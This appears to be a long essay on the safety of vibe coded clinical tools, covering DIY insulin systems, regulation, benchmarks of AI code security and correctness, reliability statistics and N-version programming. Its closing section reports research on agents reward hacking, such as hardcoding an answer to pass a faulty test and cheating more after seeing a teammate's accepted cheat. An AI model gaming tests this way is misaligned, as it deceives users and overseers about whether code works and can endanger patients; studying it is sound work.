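*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who set up their systems at home. Time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Severe lows fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because the first figure came from participants' memories of the previous three months, while the researchers reviewed each later event and counted it only if it met a strict definition. There was no comparison group, and of the participants who gave their income, 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. The study supports the claim that motivated, well-off families can use Loop safely, but it doesn't show that anyone could.

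Lal and colleagues judge open-source systems safe and effective, but one of them helped create OpenAPS. *Translating data into decisions for open source AID systems*, from ADCES, an American association of diabetes educators, says these systems lack some of the "guardrails" of commercial products, so users can choose inappropriate settings.

Regulators have mostly discouraged home building without punishing it. In May 2019 the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warned patients against unauthorized diabetes devices. It had one report of an insulin overdose, in a patient who combined an illegally marketed glucose sensor with an unauthorized dosing system. The patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The FDA used the word "illegally" only for companies that sold such products.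 It advised patients who assembled their own systems to talk to a doctor and use reviewed devices. It later cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of the same community, for general use. Strangers can therefore receive that software, but only after an outside body has examined the evidence for it.

The community makes a similar distinction. AAPS tells users that they may legally build the app for themselves but "must not give a copy to others". Diabettech similarly says that European rules govern people who supply devices, and that someone who compiles an app for personal use is not supplying it to anyone. Hospitals that make software for their own patients face different rules.

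Children are a borderline case. In Lum and colleagues' study, 236 of the 558 participants were under 14, and a parent presumably set up the dosing program for most of them. Under Willison's rule, that is building for another person. But the usual reasons for worry are weaker here. Parents already make medical decisions for their children, watch the glucose readings closely, often through the night, and can stop using the program at any time. A bad outcome would be a catastrophe for them too. Hospital staff have none of this closeness with a patient they met yesterday. Even so, *Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Children and Adolescents and Their Caregivers*, a study of families who use these systems, stresses that the child should be involved and agree, and reports that some doctors were reluctant to support a system that no regulator had approved.

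### How an audience grows

A personal tool usually becomes a ward's tool without anyone deciding that it should. The nurse might first make her calculator to practice for a drug-calculation exam. Once she has passed, she uses it at work to check her own sums. A colleague on the night shift asks for the link. Somebody saves it on the shared computer under "Dose calc", and a temporary nurse later opens it and assumes the hospital provided it.

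As more people use the tool, more patients are exposed to its faults, and the faults become more likely to appear. The nurse who wrote the prompt knows that the weight box expects kilograms, so she is the person least likely to type pounds. Willison says he now values two weeks of daily use above tests and documentation, since an AI can produce impressive versions of both in half an hour. That is sensible when he is choosing tools for himself, but the nurse's two weeks only show that the calculator works for her. Similarly, the Therac-20's fuses blew most often when new students used its console.

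Enthusiasm can quickly widen a program's audience from the person who wrote it to people less able to question its answers. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, jlengelbrecht describes a program that uses AI to analyze readings from glucose monitors and insulin pumps. He is a software engineer with type 1 diabetes who built it for himself after months without a specialist, then released it to everyone. He did not describe it as vibe coded, and it doesn't control the pump. One commenter with diabetes didn't need it, but wrote that "for kids or the elderly, I see a use case". Another replied that those were exactly the people who might not be able to judge a convincing wrong answer.

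Web links make this worse, because sharing a program takes a single message. Each AAPS user has to build a separate copy and work through the objectives. Building is easier now that the project recommends doing it in a web browser, but the objectives still include an exam and waiting periods. A vibe coded web tool has no such requirements unless its builder adds them.

If the nurse had made a spreadsheet instead and later added a unit beside the weight box, the old version would stay on every computer where a colleague had saved it. With a web page, she can correct the tool for everyone at once, and she could record what people typed into it. Diabettech describes the same dilemma for AI features in insulin apps. A developer who runs a central service can see what it told people and withdraw a bad version within the hour, but becomes a supplier with a manufacturer's duties. Handing over only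 the code avoids those duties, but then the developer never learns what happened to the users.

Clinicians who build software may not notice when they cross that line. In *Medical Device Regulation*, a chapter in a handbook for clinicians who program, pacharanero warns that software that calculates something clinical may legally be a medical device, and adds that most readers want to skip the chapter.

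### The audience of advice

An opinion about vibe coding can be right for its intended audience and dangerous for other readers. Karpathy said his weekend projects mostly worked, but he could have read the code if he had needed to, and nothing serious depended on it. In an essay also called *Vibe Coding*, Osmani describes him as an expert deliberately not using his skills, and says some people missed the joke and took it for a general method.

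A clinic manager who hears that "it works" may not hear those conditions. A program worked for Karpathy if it did roughly what he wanted on his screen, but a clinic's software also has to work when a patient's notes are incomplete or a colleague enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Success stories are also a skewed sample, because people are more eager to post about an app that worked than one they abandoned.

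alexandrelheinen, in *Where to do Vibe Coding*, an engineer's blog post, blames much of the public confusion on arguments that are correct at one level of risk and that people then apply at another. His own advice could suffer the same fate. He puts internal tools among the safe uses, because the user catches a wrong output immediately and fixes it in minutes, and he rules out safety-critical software, with aircraft, cars and industrial machines as his examples. A nurse could easily file her calculator under internal tools. Only the hospital's staff use it, and it looks nothing like a collision-avoidance system.

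Warnings can reach the wrong audience in the same way. Someone who reads that vibe coding is grossly irresponsible, without learning that the warning is about software that affects other people, may give up on a harmless program for planning their own study. Willison handled this better than most in 2025 by addressing his rules to people who were just starting to build software. He told them to keep the stakes low, to ask whether a bug could harm someone, and to consult someone more experienced before sharing anything. In a hospital, the builder should also consult a children's pharmacist, who is more likely than a programmer to ask whether a weight was entered in pounds.

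Clinicians who write about their own tools can do the same for their readers by describing their checks along with the result. If a doctor posts that she made a dose calculator in ten minutes and it works, but doesn't mention that she still looks up every dose in the formulary, readers who follow her example won't know to do that check.

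## How often AI-written code is wrong or insecure

How much a doctor gains by looking up each dose in the formulary depends on how often her calculator is wrong, which depends partly on how often AI systems write faulty code. Researchers mostly study faulty AI code with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the results. The failure rates vary widely because the tasks differ in difficulty and researchers count different things as failures. None of the main benchmarks measures how often a small tool made by an amateur gives a wrong answer that matters to a patient.

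### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers who run an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge. They often reject code that runs correctly, for example because it fixes only half of a problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark modeled on that decision. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They score solutions against a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that misses any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

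When the benchmark came out in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. Two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI coding tools, so neither has much reason to make AI code look worse than it is.

The 49.1% is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because solutions that clear every blocking criterion can still lose marks elsewhere. If the headline score is a plain average, at least 49.1% of solutions cleared the blocking criteria, and probably more did. For example, if the solutions that cleared them earned 80% of the marks on average, about 61% of all solutions cleared them, and almost four in ten had a fault serious enough to block a merge.

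The tasks are also deliberately hard. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark, and its score fell by nine points on the new version, which has 43% more blocking criteria and requires larger code changes. A dose calculator is much easier to program than a change to a large codebase, so these scores are not evidence that half of all vibe coded calculators are broken.

The criteria that Cognition groups under "thoroughness" are closer to what goes wrong in a hospital. They cover unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code, such as fixing a reported bug in a similar part of the program too. Suppose the nurse notices the trouble with pounds in her paracetamol calculator and asks for a unit beside the weight box. If her ibuprofen page has the same box, a thorough agent fixes both, but a less thorough one fixes only the box she mentioned,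 and she believes the problem is solved.

An agent working on an established project can also learn from the existing code what the maintainers expect. The nurse starts with an empty folder, so the agent can't learn from existing code that parents sometimes give weights in pounds.

Passing tests is a weaker standard than a maintainer's approval. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after criticism, so METR doesn't treat the result as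 a limit on what agents can do. A vibe coder does give an agent feedback, but only about what appears on the screen.

### Code that works but is not secure

Most security flaws go unnoticed in normal use because the program behaves as expected until somebody attacks it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how much working code has such flaws.

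The tasks were drawn from more than 20,000 recorded repairs of security flaws in open-source software. Each task uses a feature that a human programmer wrote insecurely and somebody later repaired. An AI agent deleted the feature's code from the version before the repair. Another agent wrote a request that described what the feature should do but left out the security problem, since a vibe coder usually wouldn't know about it. The agent under test then had to write the feature again.

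Each solution is run through the project's ordinary tests, which check whether the feature works, and security tests, which check whether the old flaw has come back. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the ordinary tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also checked the security tests by hand, so that a secure solution written in a different style would not fail. This left 186 tasks covering 79 kinds of weakness.

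In their own experiments, the most successful combination was Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, running in an agent program called SWE-agent. 57% of its solutions worked, and 11.8% both worked and were secure. In one task, it wrote a password check for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The check accepted and rejected passwords correctly, so anyone trying out the login page would have seen nothing wrong. But in some cases it responded immediately instead of taking the usual time, and an attacker could use that difference to work out which usernames exist.

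Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, reruns SusVibes as models come out. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) presented the company's first results in April, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) added two new models in September.

| Model and agent program | Source | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure | Secure share of the working solutions |
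|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | Haynes | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Haynes | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Haynes | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | Compagna | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |

Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure and 89 still had the vulnerability. About six months earlier, Opus 4.6 had written working code almost as often, but its code was secure only about a fifth as often. This difference in security would have been hard to notice just by running the programs.

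The agent program a model runs in also affects how often its code is correct and secure. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, Claude Fable 5 produced working and secure code on 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Endor discards solutions that an agent copied from the project's history or recalled from its training, so its scores are stricter than a raw count.

Haynes gives an example of how small these flaws can be. Vyper is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One of its features has to copy a list's contents before it records the list's length. If a programmer swaps those two lines, every ordinary test still passes, but an attacker can get data written where it doesn't belong. Fable 5.1 put the lines in the right order, but a person who can't read code couldn't tell.

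Asking the AI to be careful helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness each task involved, the share of all solutions that were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell slightly. When the agent had to list the likely weaknesses itself before starting, 14.5% of solutions were secure, but the share that worked fell from 57% to 50%. Newer models may respond better to such hints, but Endor already instructs its agents to follow good security practice, so the September scores already reflect that kind of reminder.

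These percentages are not error rates for AI-written code in general, because every SusVibes task is a place where a human programmer had already made a mistake. The security tests also look for one known flaw, so a solution that passes may contain a different one. But the result does not depend on a single benchmark. *SecureVibeBench*, a separate set of 105 C and C++ tasks, recreates the moments at which real flaws first entered 41 projects. Its best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from 2025, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases, according to Papernotes' *SecureVibeBench*.

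Security research matters for the 20 kg child even though an attacker is not the main danger to her. A security hole, like the calculator's missing unit, goes unnoticed by anyone who tests only the inputs they expect.

### Veracode's tests and what an average hides

Veracode, which sells security tools, has tested more than 100 models in four rounds. The average security pass rate has gone from 55% to 56%, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). In the latest round, 11 new models attempted 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) adds that almost all the code could be compiled, but that without specific guidance on security the models failed nearly 44% of the time.

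Veracode's flat trend and Endor's rising one can both be right. Veracode averages over many models, including small ones, and published in July, before Endor tested Fable 5.1 and Astra. Endor follows the strongest models inside agents that can run their code and revise it. Endor's trend is more relevant to someone choosing a tool in December 2026, as long as they use one of the strongest models. Both companies profit from worry about insecure code, but Endor's results have some protection against bias because university researchers designed the benchmark, and Endor's rerun of their original tests gave similar results.

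Results also vary widely around the 56% average, depending on the type of flaw. In the 2025 round, models avoided weak encryption methods 85.6% of the time and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, 80.4% of the time. They avoided two other flaws only 13.5% and 12% of the time, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. One of these is cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays text that a user typed without disabling any code in it, so the code runs in the browser of the next person who opens the page. The pass rate for this flaw is still only 15%, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

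A ward handover list is this type of page, because several people type notes into it and others read them. For someone building one, the 15% figure is more informative than the 56% figure.

These problems predate vibe coding. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) cites an early evaluation in which about 40% of 1,689 AI-generated programs contained known weaknesses. That is close to Veracode's 44%, but the tasks differ too much to infer a trend from the two numbers.

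### Why 98% can be a bad score

If a dose calculator is right for 98% of the weights that staff enter, and a ward uses it 40 times a day, it gives about 290 wrong doses a year. These errors won't be spread evenly, because a program usually makes the same mistake every time it gets the same kind of input. The 2% might be every weight entered in pounds, or every premature baby's weight. On a ward that treats few premature babies, the calculator could have excellent average accuracy and still give the wrong dose for each of them.

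Averages also hide a similar problem in AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with slight changes to the wording, names or picture. Every model answered every question six times.

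On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weaker models dropped much more, one of them to 18.6%.

A few wrong answers can lower a model's score sharply. Suppose a model answers three questions in a group correctly on all six tries, and the fourth correctly on five of six. It has been right 23 times out of 24, or 96%. The score for the fourth question is the chance that four of its six answers, picked at random, are all correct. There are 15 ways to pick four answers, and only five leave out the wrong one, so the chance is one in three, and the model's score for the whole group is 33%.

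The top models would have done even worse if their mistakes had been spread at random. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on each try, would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure of 86% suggests that mistakes cluster, so that a model gets most questions right every time and repeatedly gets a few wrong. That is helpful if someone knows which few, but a person who tried ten questions and saw ten right answers would not know.

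The exam has its own limits as evidence about hospital software, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and the models answered without tools and wrote no programs. An ordinary finished program is also more consistent than the model that wrote it. The nurse's calculator, for example, will turn 20 kg into 300 mg every time. But whenever she asks the model for a change, the same request may produce a good version or a faulty one.

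Some tools also call a language model each time someone uses them, so consistency matters at every use. A tool that reads photographed drug charts would be a worrying example, because errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

### AI-built apps on the open web

Unlike benchmarks of coding agents, surveys of published apps include mistakes that have nothing to do with the code. Red Access, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly reachable "assets" that people had built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*.

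One exposed hospital app contained patients' complaints, staff schedules and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Another contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Axios itself checked several exposed apps, including a health company's internal list of clinical trials in the United Kingdom, but did not name the hospital app among those it had verified.

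Some of the app-building tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. A builder who reviewed every line of code could have missed this, because the mistake was in the settings. Google and other search engines also indexed many of the apps, so a stranger could find one by accident.

The platforms disputed parts of the account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change it with one click. He also complained that Red Access had gone to the press after giving the company only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. Lovable said it was still investigating, but that the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details it could act on. Base44 said that Red Access had withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made those apps public. Netlify did not reply.

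Their objections weaken the 380,000 figure more than the smaller one. Many of those assets were probably meant to be public, as most websites are. The 1.3% also isn't the rate at which vibe-coded apps leak, because Red Access counted only apps that anyone could reach. But nobody intends to publish a hospital's notes of what patients told their doctors, and those patients could not have made the notes private themselves.

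Smaller audits found higher rates. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite an audit of 1,645 apps built on a single platform, which found that roughly 10% leaked personal information. About 70% had switched off row-level security, a database rule that can restrict each user to their own records. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe coded apps that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. A vulnerability can be trivial, so the 10% leak rate is more useful to a hospital.

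A medical practice in Switzerland used AI to build its own patient record system. Such systems usually list allergies and current medicines, so a flaw that let outsiders change entries could injure patients as well as expose their information.

### Has anyone been injured?

In July 2026, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi reported finding no incident traced to a vibe coded clinical tool in either the academic literature or MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. Their literature search ended in February 2026, a year after Karpathy's post, so their review would miss any injury reported since then.

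Clinicians do use vibe coded tools. The same paper describes how ophthalmologists used data from 1,268 eyes to build a calculation aid for laser eye surgery entirely by prompting, and how other clinicians gave teaching tools to patients. According to the paper, the most likely reason for the lack of incidents is that clinicians have been publishing vibe coded tools only since 2025.

Time is part of the explanation, but so is the way hospitals and companies report harm. Device manufacturers must by law report serious injuries to the FDA. A nurse who made a calculator probably doesn't think of herself as a manufacturer, and her colleagues may not think of a web page as a device. If an error in the calculator led to a child receiving 660 mg instead of 300 mg, the hospital would probably record it as the prescriber's dosing error. The incident form might not mention the calculator, let alone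 that an AI system wrote it. Errors in professional software can also go unnoticed for a long time, as they did with QRISK2.

The absence of reports is still weak evidence that hospitals aren't using large numbers of vibe coded tools that often cause sudden, obvious injuries, because somebody would probably have connected the two by now. We can learn very little from it about harm that looks like ordinary illness or human error. We also can't use it to estimate a rate of injury, because nobody knows how many of these tools are in use. An absence of injuries would be quite reassuring if 10,000 calculators had been closely observed for a year, but it would mean almost nothing if there were only ten.

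### Human programmers make mistakes too

People wrote the software in the Therac-25 and the faulty code mapping behind the QRISK2 errors. One reasonable objection is therefore that hospitals should welcome imperfect AI-written code if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. The evidence doesn't refute this objection.

SusVibes can't show whether AI writes more secure code than human programmers, because it includes only tasks where the original human version failed the security tests. Fable 5.1 avoided the flaw in 67 of those cases, but the benchmark leaves out all the features that people wrote securely the first time. *SecureVibeBench* also argues that unequal conditions have made fair comparisons between humans and agents infeasible.

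Other benchmarks contain some evidence of human error. When Cognition audited its tasks, it often found subtle problems in solutions taken from the original projects, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole in the project's code. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people answering alone were right 90.8% of the time on questions where the best models scored 96% to 98%. The comparison is rough because people answered only one question from each group, but Kelly and colleagues attribute all of the human misses to human error rather than ambiguous questions.

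The most direct experiment in these sources is a 2023 study that Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite. People who wrote security-sensitive code with an AI assistant produced more vulnerabilities than people without one, but rated their code as more secure. AI assistants were far weaker then than today's agents. It is unclear whether a skilled programmer now makes more or fewer mistakes than the best agent on a given task, and on routine work the agent may well make fewer.

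That would be a good argument for agentic programming, but it is a much weaker one for vibe coding. Patients are exposed to the mistakes that remain after checking, and a programmer's code often goes through review and tests before it reaches a ward. Haynes estimates that having an engineer review all 156 working solutions from Fable 5.1's SusVibes run would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the computing. The engineer would have to review the 67 secure solutions too, because nobody would know in advance which they were.

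For the nurse's calculator, the comparison that matters is still with working out doses by hand, and nobody in these studies made it.

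## What it takes to show that software is safe

A ward could make that comparison itself by recording how often staff get doses wrong with the calculator and how often on paper. It would have to decide how many doses to record and who would supply the right answers, and allow for errors so rare that none happened during the trial. Engineers who work on aircraft and radiotherapy machines have the same problems, and much of their vocabulary applies to a small web page.

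### Verification, validation and the safety case

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. People can easily be confident without good evidence, as was the AECL engineer who reportedly told the hospital in Tyler that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient.

Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the need in real use. The nurse's dose calculator passes verification because it always multiplies the number in the weight box by 15, as she asked. It fails validation because the ward needed a safe dose for a child whose weight might be entered in pounds. A programmer can verify the calculator at a desk, but validating it requires watching busy colleagues use it.

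Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the test or proof that checks it. People can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. For example, an agent might, without being asked, round doses to the nearest 50 mg to make the screen tidier. A 5.5 kg baby would then get 100 mg instead of 82.5 mg, about a fifth too much.

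A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, drew on methods for handling software design faults and for assessing hazardous industrial plant. A safety case for the calculator might start from the claim that children on this ward are at least as safe with it as without it. For that to be true, the arithmetic must be right for every weight, and staff must notice when a weight is in the wrong unit. Tests or a proof can support the claim about arithmetic. The claim about units depends on how staff behave, so more tests of the multiplication would not support it.

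### How much a run of clean tests is worth

Suppose the nurse tries 30 weights, works out each dose by hand, and finds that the calculator is right every time. Let p be the chance that any one use gives a wrong answer. The chance of a right answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of 30 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. If p were 20%, she would get 30 right answers in only about one in 800 such tests, so she can rule out an error rate that high. If p were 9.5%, she would get them in 5% of tests. By convention, people rule out an error rate, with 95% confidence, if it would produce a result like hers less than 5% of the time. The calculator's error rate could therefore still be as high as 9.5%.

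By the same reasoning, the highest error rate not ruled out after n tries is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Uses in a row without an error | Error rate still open | Wrong doses a year at that rate, with 40 uses a day | Time needed to collect the uses |
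|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,390 | less than a day |
| 300 | 1% | about 145 | just over a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 75 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 | about two years |

The rate in the table is the highest that the evidence does not rule out, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero.

The number of error-free uses a ward needs depends on what it is comparing the calculator with. If staff get one dose in 100 wrong on paper, about 300 error-free uses would show that the calculator is no worse. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk because surgeons make mistakes fairly often.

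Aircraft need much stronger evidence. A common requirement for critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) gives a related calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure, and running 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years.

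Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. To expect even odds of a billion failure-free hours, they must have already seen a billion or have strong evidence from another source. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

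Testing can still be useful for hospital tools. Butler and Finelli noted that it can establish even ultra-high reliability when a system gets few inputs in real use and testers can run it quickly. A flight computer may take ten inputs a second, whereas the ward uses its calculator 40 times a day. At a tenth of a second per test, a computer could test 30,000 weights in 50 minutes.

The difficulty is that the 3/n rule holds only under certain assumptions, and a quick automated run can easily break them:

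- Someone must recognize every wrong answer. Butler and Finelli warned that working out the right answer often takes longer than running the program. Nobody is going to work out 30,000 doses by hand, and 660 mg doesn't look wrong.
- The tries must resemble real use. If one real entry in 50 is in pounds, a random sample of 30 real entries will contain none of them about 55% of the time. A test script that generates weights in kilograms will never contain one.
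- Each try must be a fresh draw from that mix. Thirty tries of the same 20 kg child count as one.
- The chance of failure must stay constant. It may rise when new staff arrive, as the Therac-20's did with new students.
- The program must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be another long clean run. A vibe coder who asks for a small change every week has to start counting again every week.

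For a very small program, testing every possible input is better than sampling. A calculator that accepts weights from 2 to 100 kg in steps of 0.1 kg has only 981 possible inputs, so a script can try them all and compare each answer with a table that a pharmacist has approved. That would settle the arithmetic completely, provided the program handles each entry afresh and doesn't, for example, keep the last patient's weight in the box. It would not show whether users might mistakenly enter weights in pounds. For tools this simple, verification takes little effort, and most of the risk lies in validation.

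People also rely on track records, as Willison did when he left his database query unread. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a nurse's last ten vibe coded tools all worked, the eleventh has an 11/12 chance of working, or about 92%. Even that assumes the eleventh tool is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are. If somebody made ten quizzes and then a dose calculator, the quizzes' success gives little reason to trust the calculator.

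### Tests that repeat the mistake

Few vibe coders write tests themselves. They ask the agent for tests, and it often writes them after the program. If the agent takes the expected answers from the existing code, it may write a test that enters 44 and expects 660 because that is what the calculator already returns. The calculator would pass any number of such tests even if its answers were wrong.

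*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that models wrote after faulty code with tests they wrote independently of it. The tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of the independent tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counts a test as useful only if the faulty program fails it and the repaired program passes it. By this stricter measure, only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code were useful. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to write more tests that counted the faulty behavior as correct.

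*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a program that compares two pieces of text. The faulty version reported that two matching texts were different. A model given this version wrote a test that expected "different", but it wrote one that expected "the same" when given the correct version.

Writing the tests first, from a description of what the program should do, keeps them from copying the code, but it isn't enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that expected answers generated from a written description exposed more faults, but not reliably, and that people still had to check those answers. The mistake may also be in the description. The nurse's request did not mention units, so tests written from it would not check them.

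A different model could write the tests, or several models could each write the whole program, with the system using the answer that most versions give. The second approach is called *N-version programming* and predates AI coding, with separate teams writing the same program from the same specification. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions fail independently and each is wrong once in a million runs, two or more would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion.

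*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs.

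Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. The group's most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as other people.

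Knight and Leveson's experiment used small programs and a single problem. They concluded that people find the same parts of a problem hard, so having different people write the programs doesn't guarantee different errors. They did not conclude that voting is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification and made 69 attempts with five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 then made no mistakes on a million inputs. The other 21 tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

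Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle is far larger than the second. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made this same mistake.

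Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 versions, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected under independence. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program must accept, where voting would be most useful.

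Ron and colleagues are more enthusiastic about voting than Nogueira and colleagues, probably in part because the newer agents they used often wrote flawless programs even without it. In both experiments, every version was based on the same specification. If the nurse sent her request to five companies' models, several of the calculators might well turn 44 into 660. Comparing them would help her only if one showed a unit beside the weight box and she asked herself why the others didn't.

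A ward can't justify relying on several versions of its software by testing whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's safety about a thousandfold.

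### Agents that cheat on tests

An agent can also get its code through a test without solving the problem. Suppose the nurse writes her own tests, which is good practice, but mistypes one so that it expects 330 mg for a 20 kg child instead of 300 mg. Correct code would fail that test. The agent should report that the test looks wrong, but it could instead add a line that shows 330 mg whenever the weight is exactly 20 kg, and every test would pass.

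Vaid (2026) gave agents this kind of choice in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that code could pass only by cheating, and the instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see each other's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

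Agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A vibe coder who types "keep going until all the tests pass" sends a similar message.

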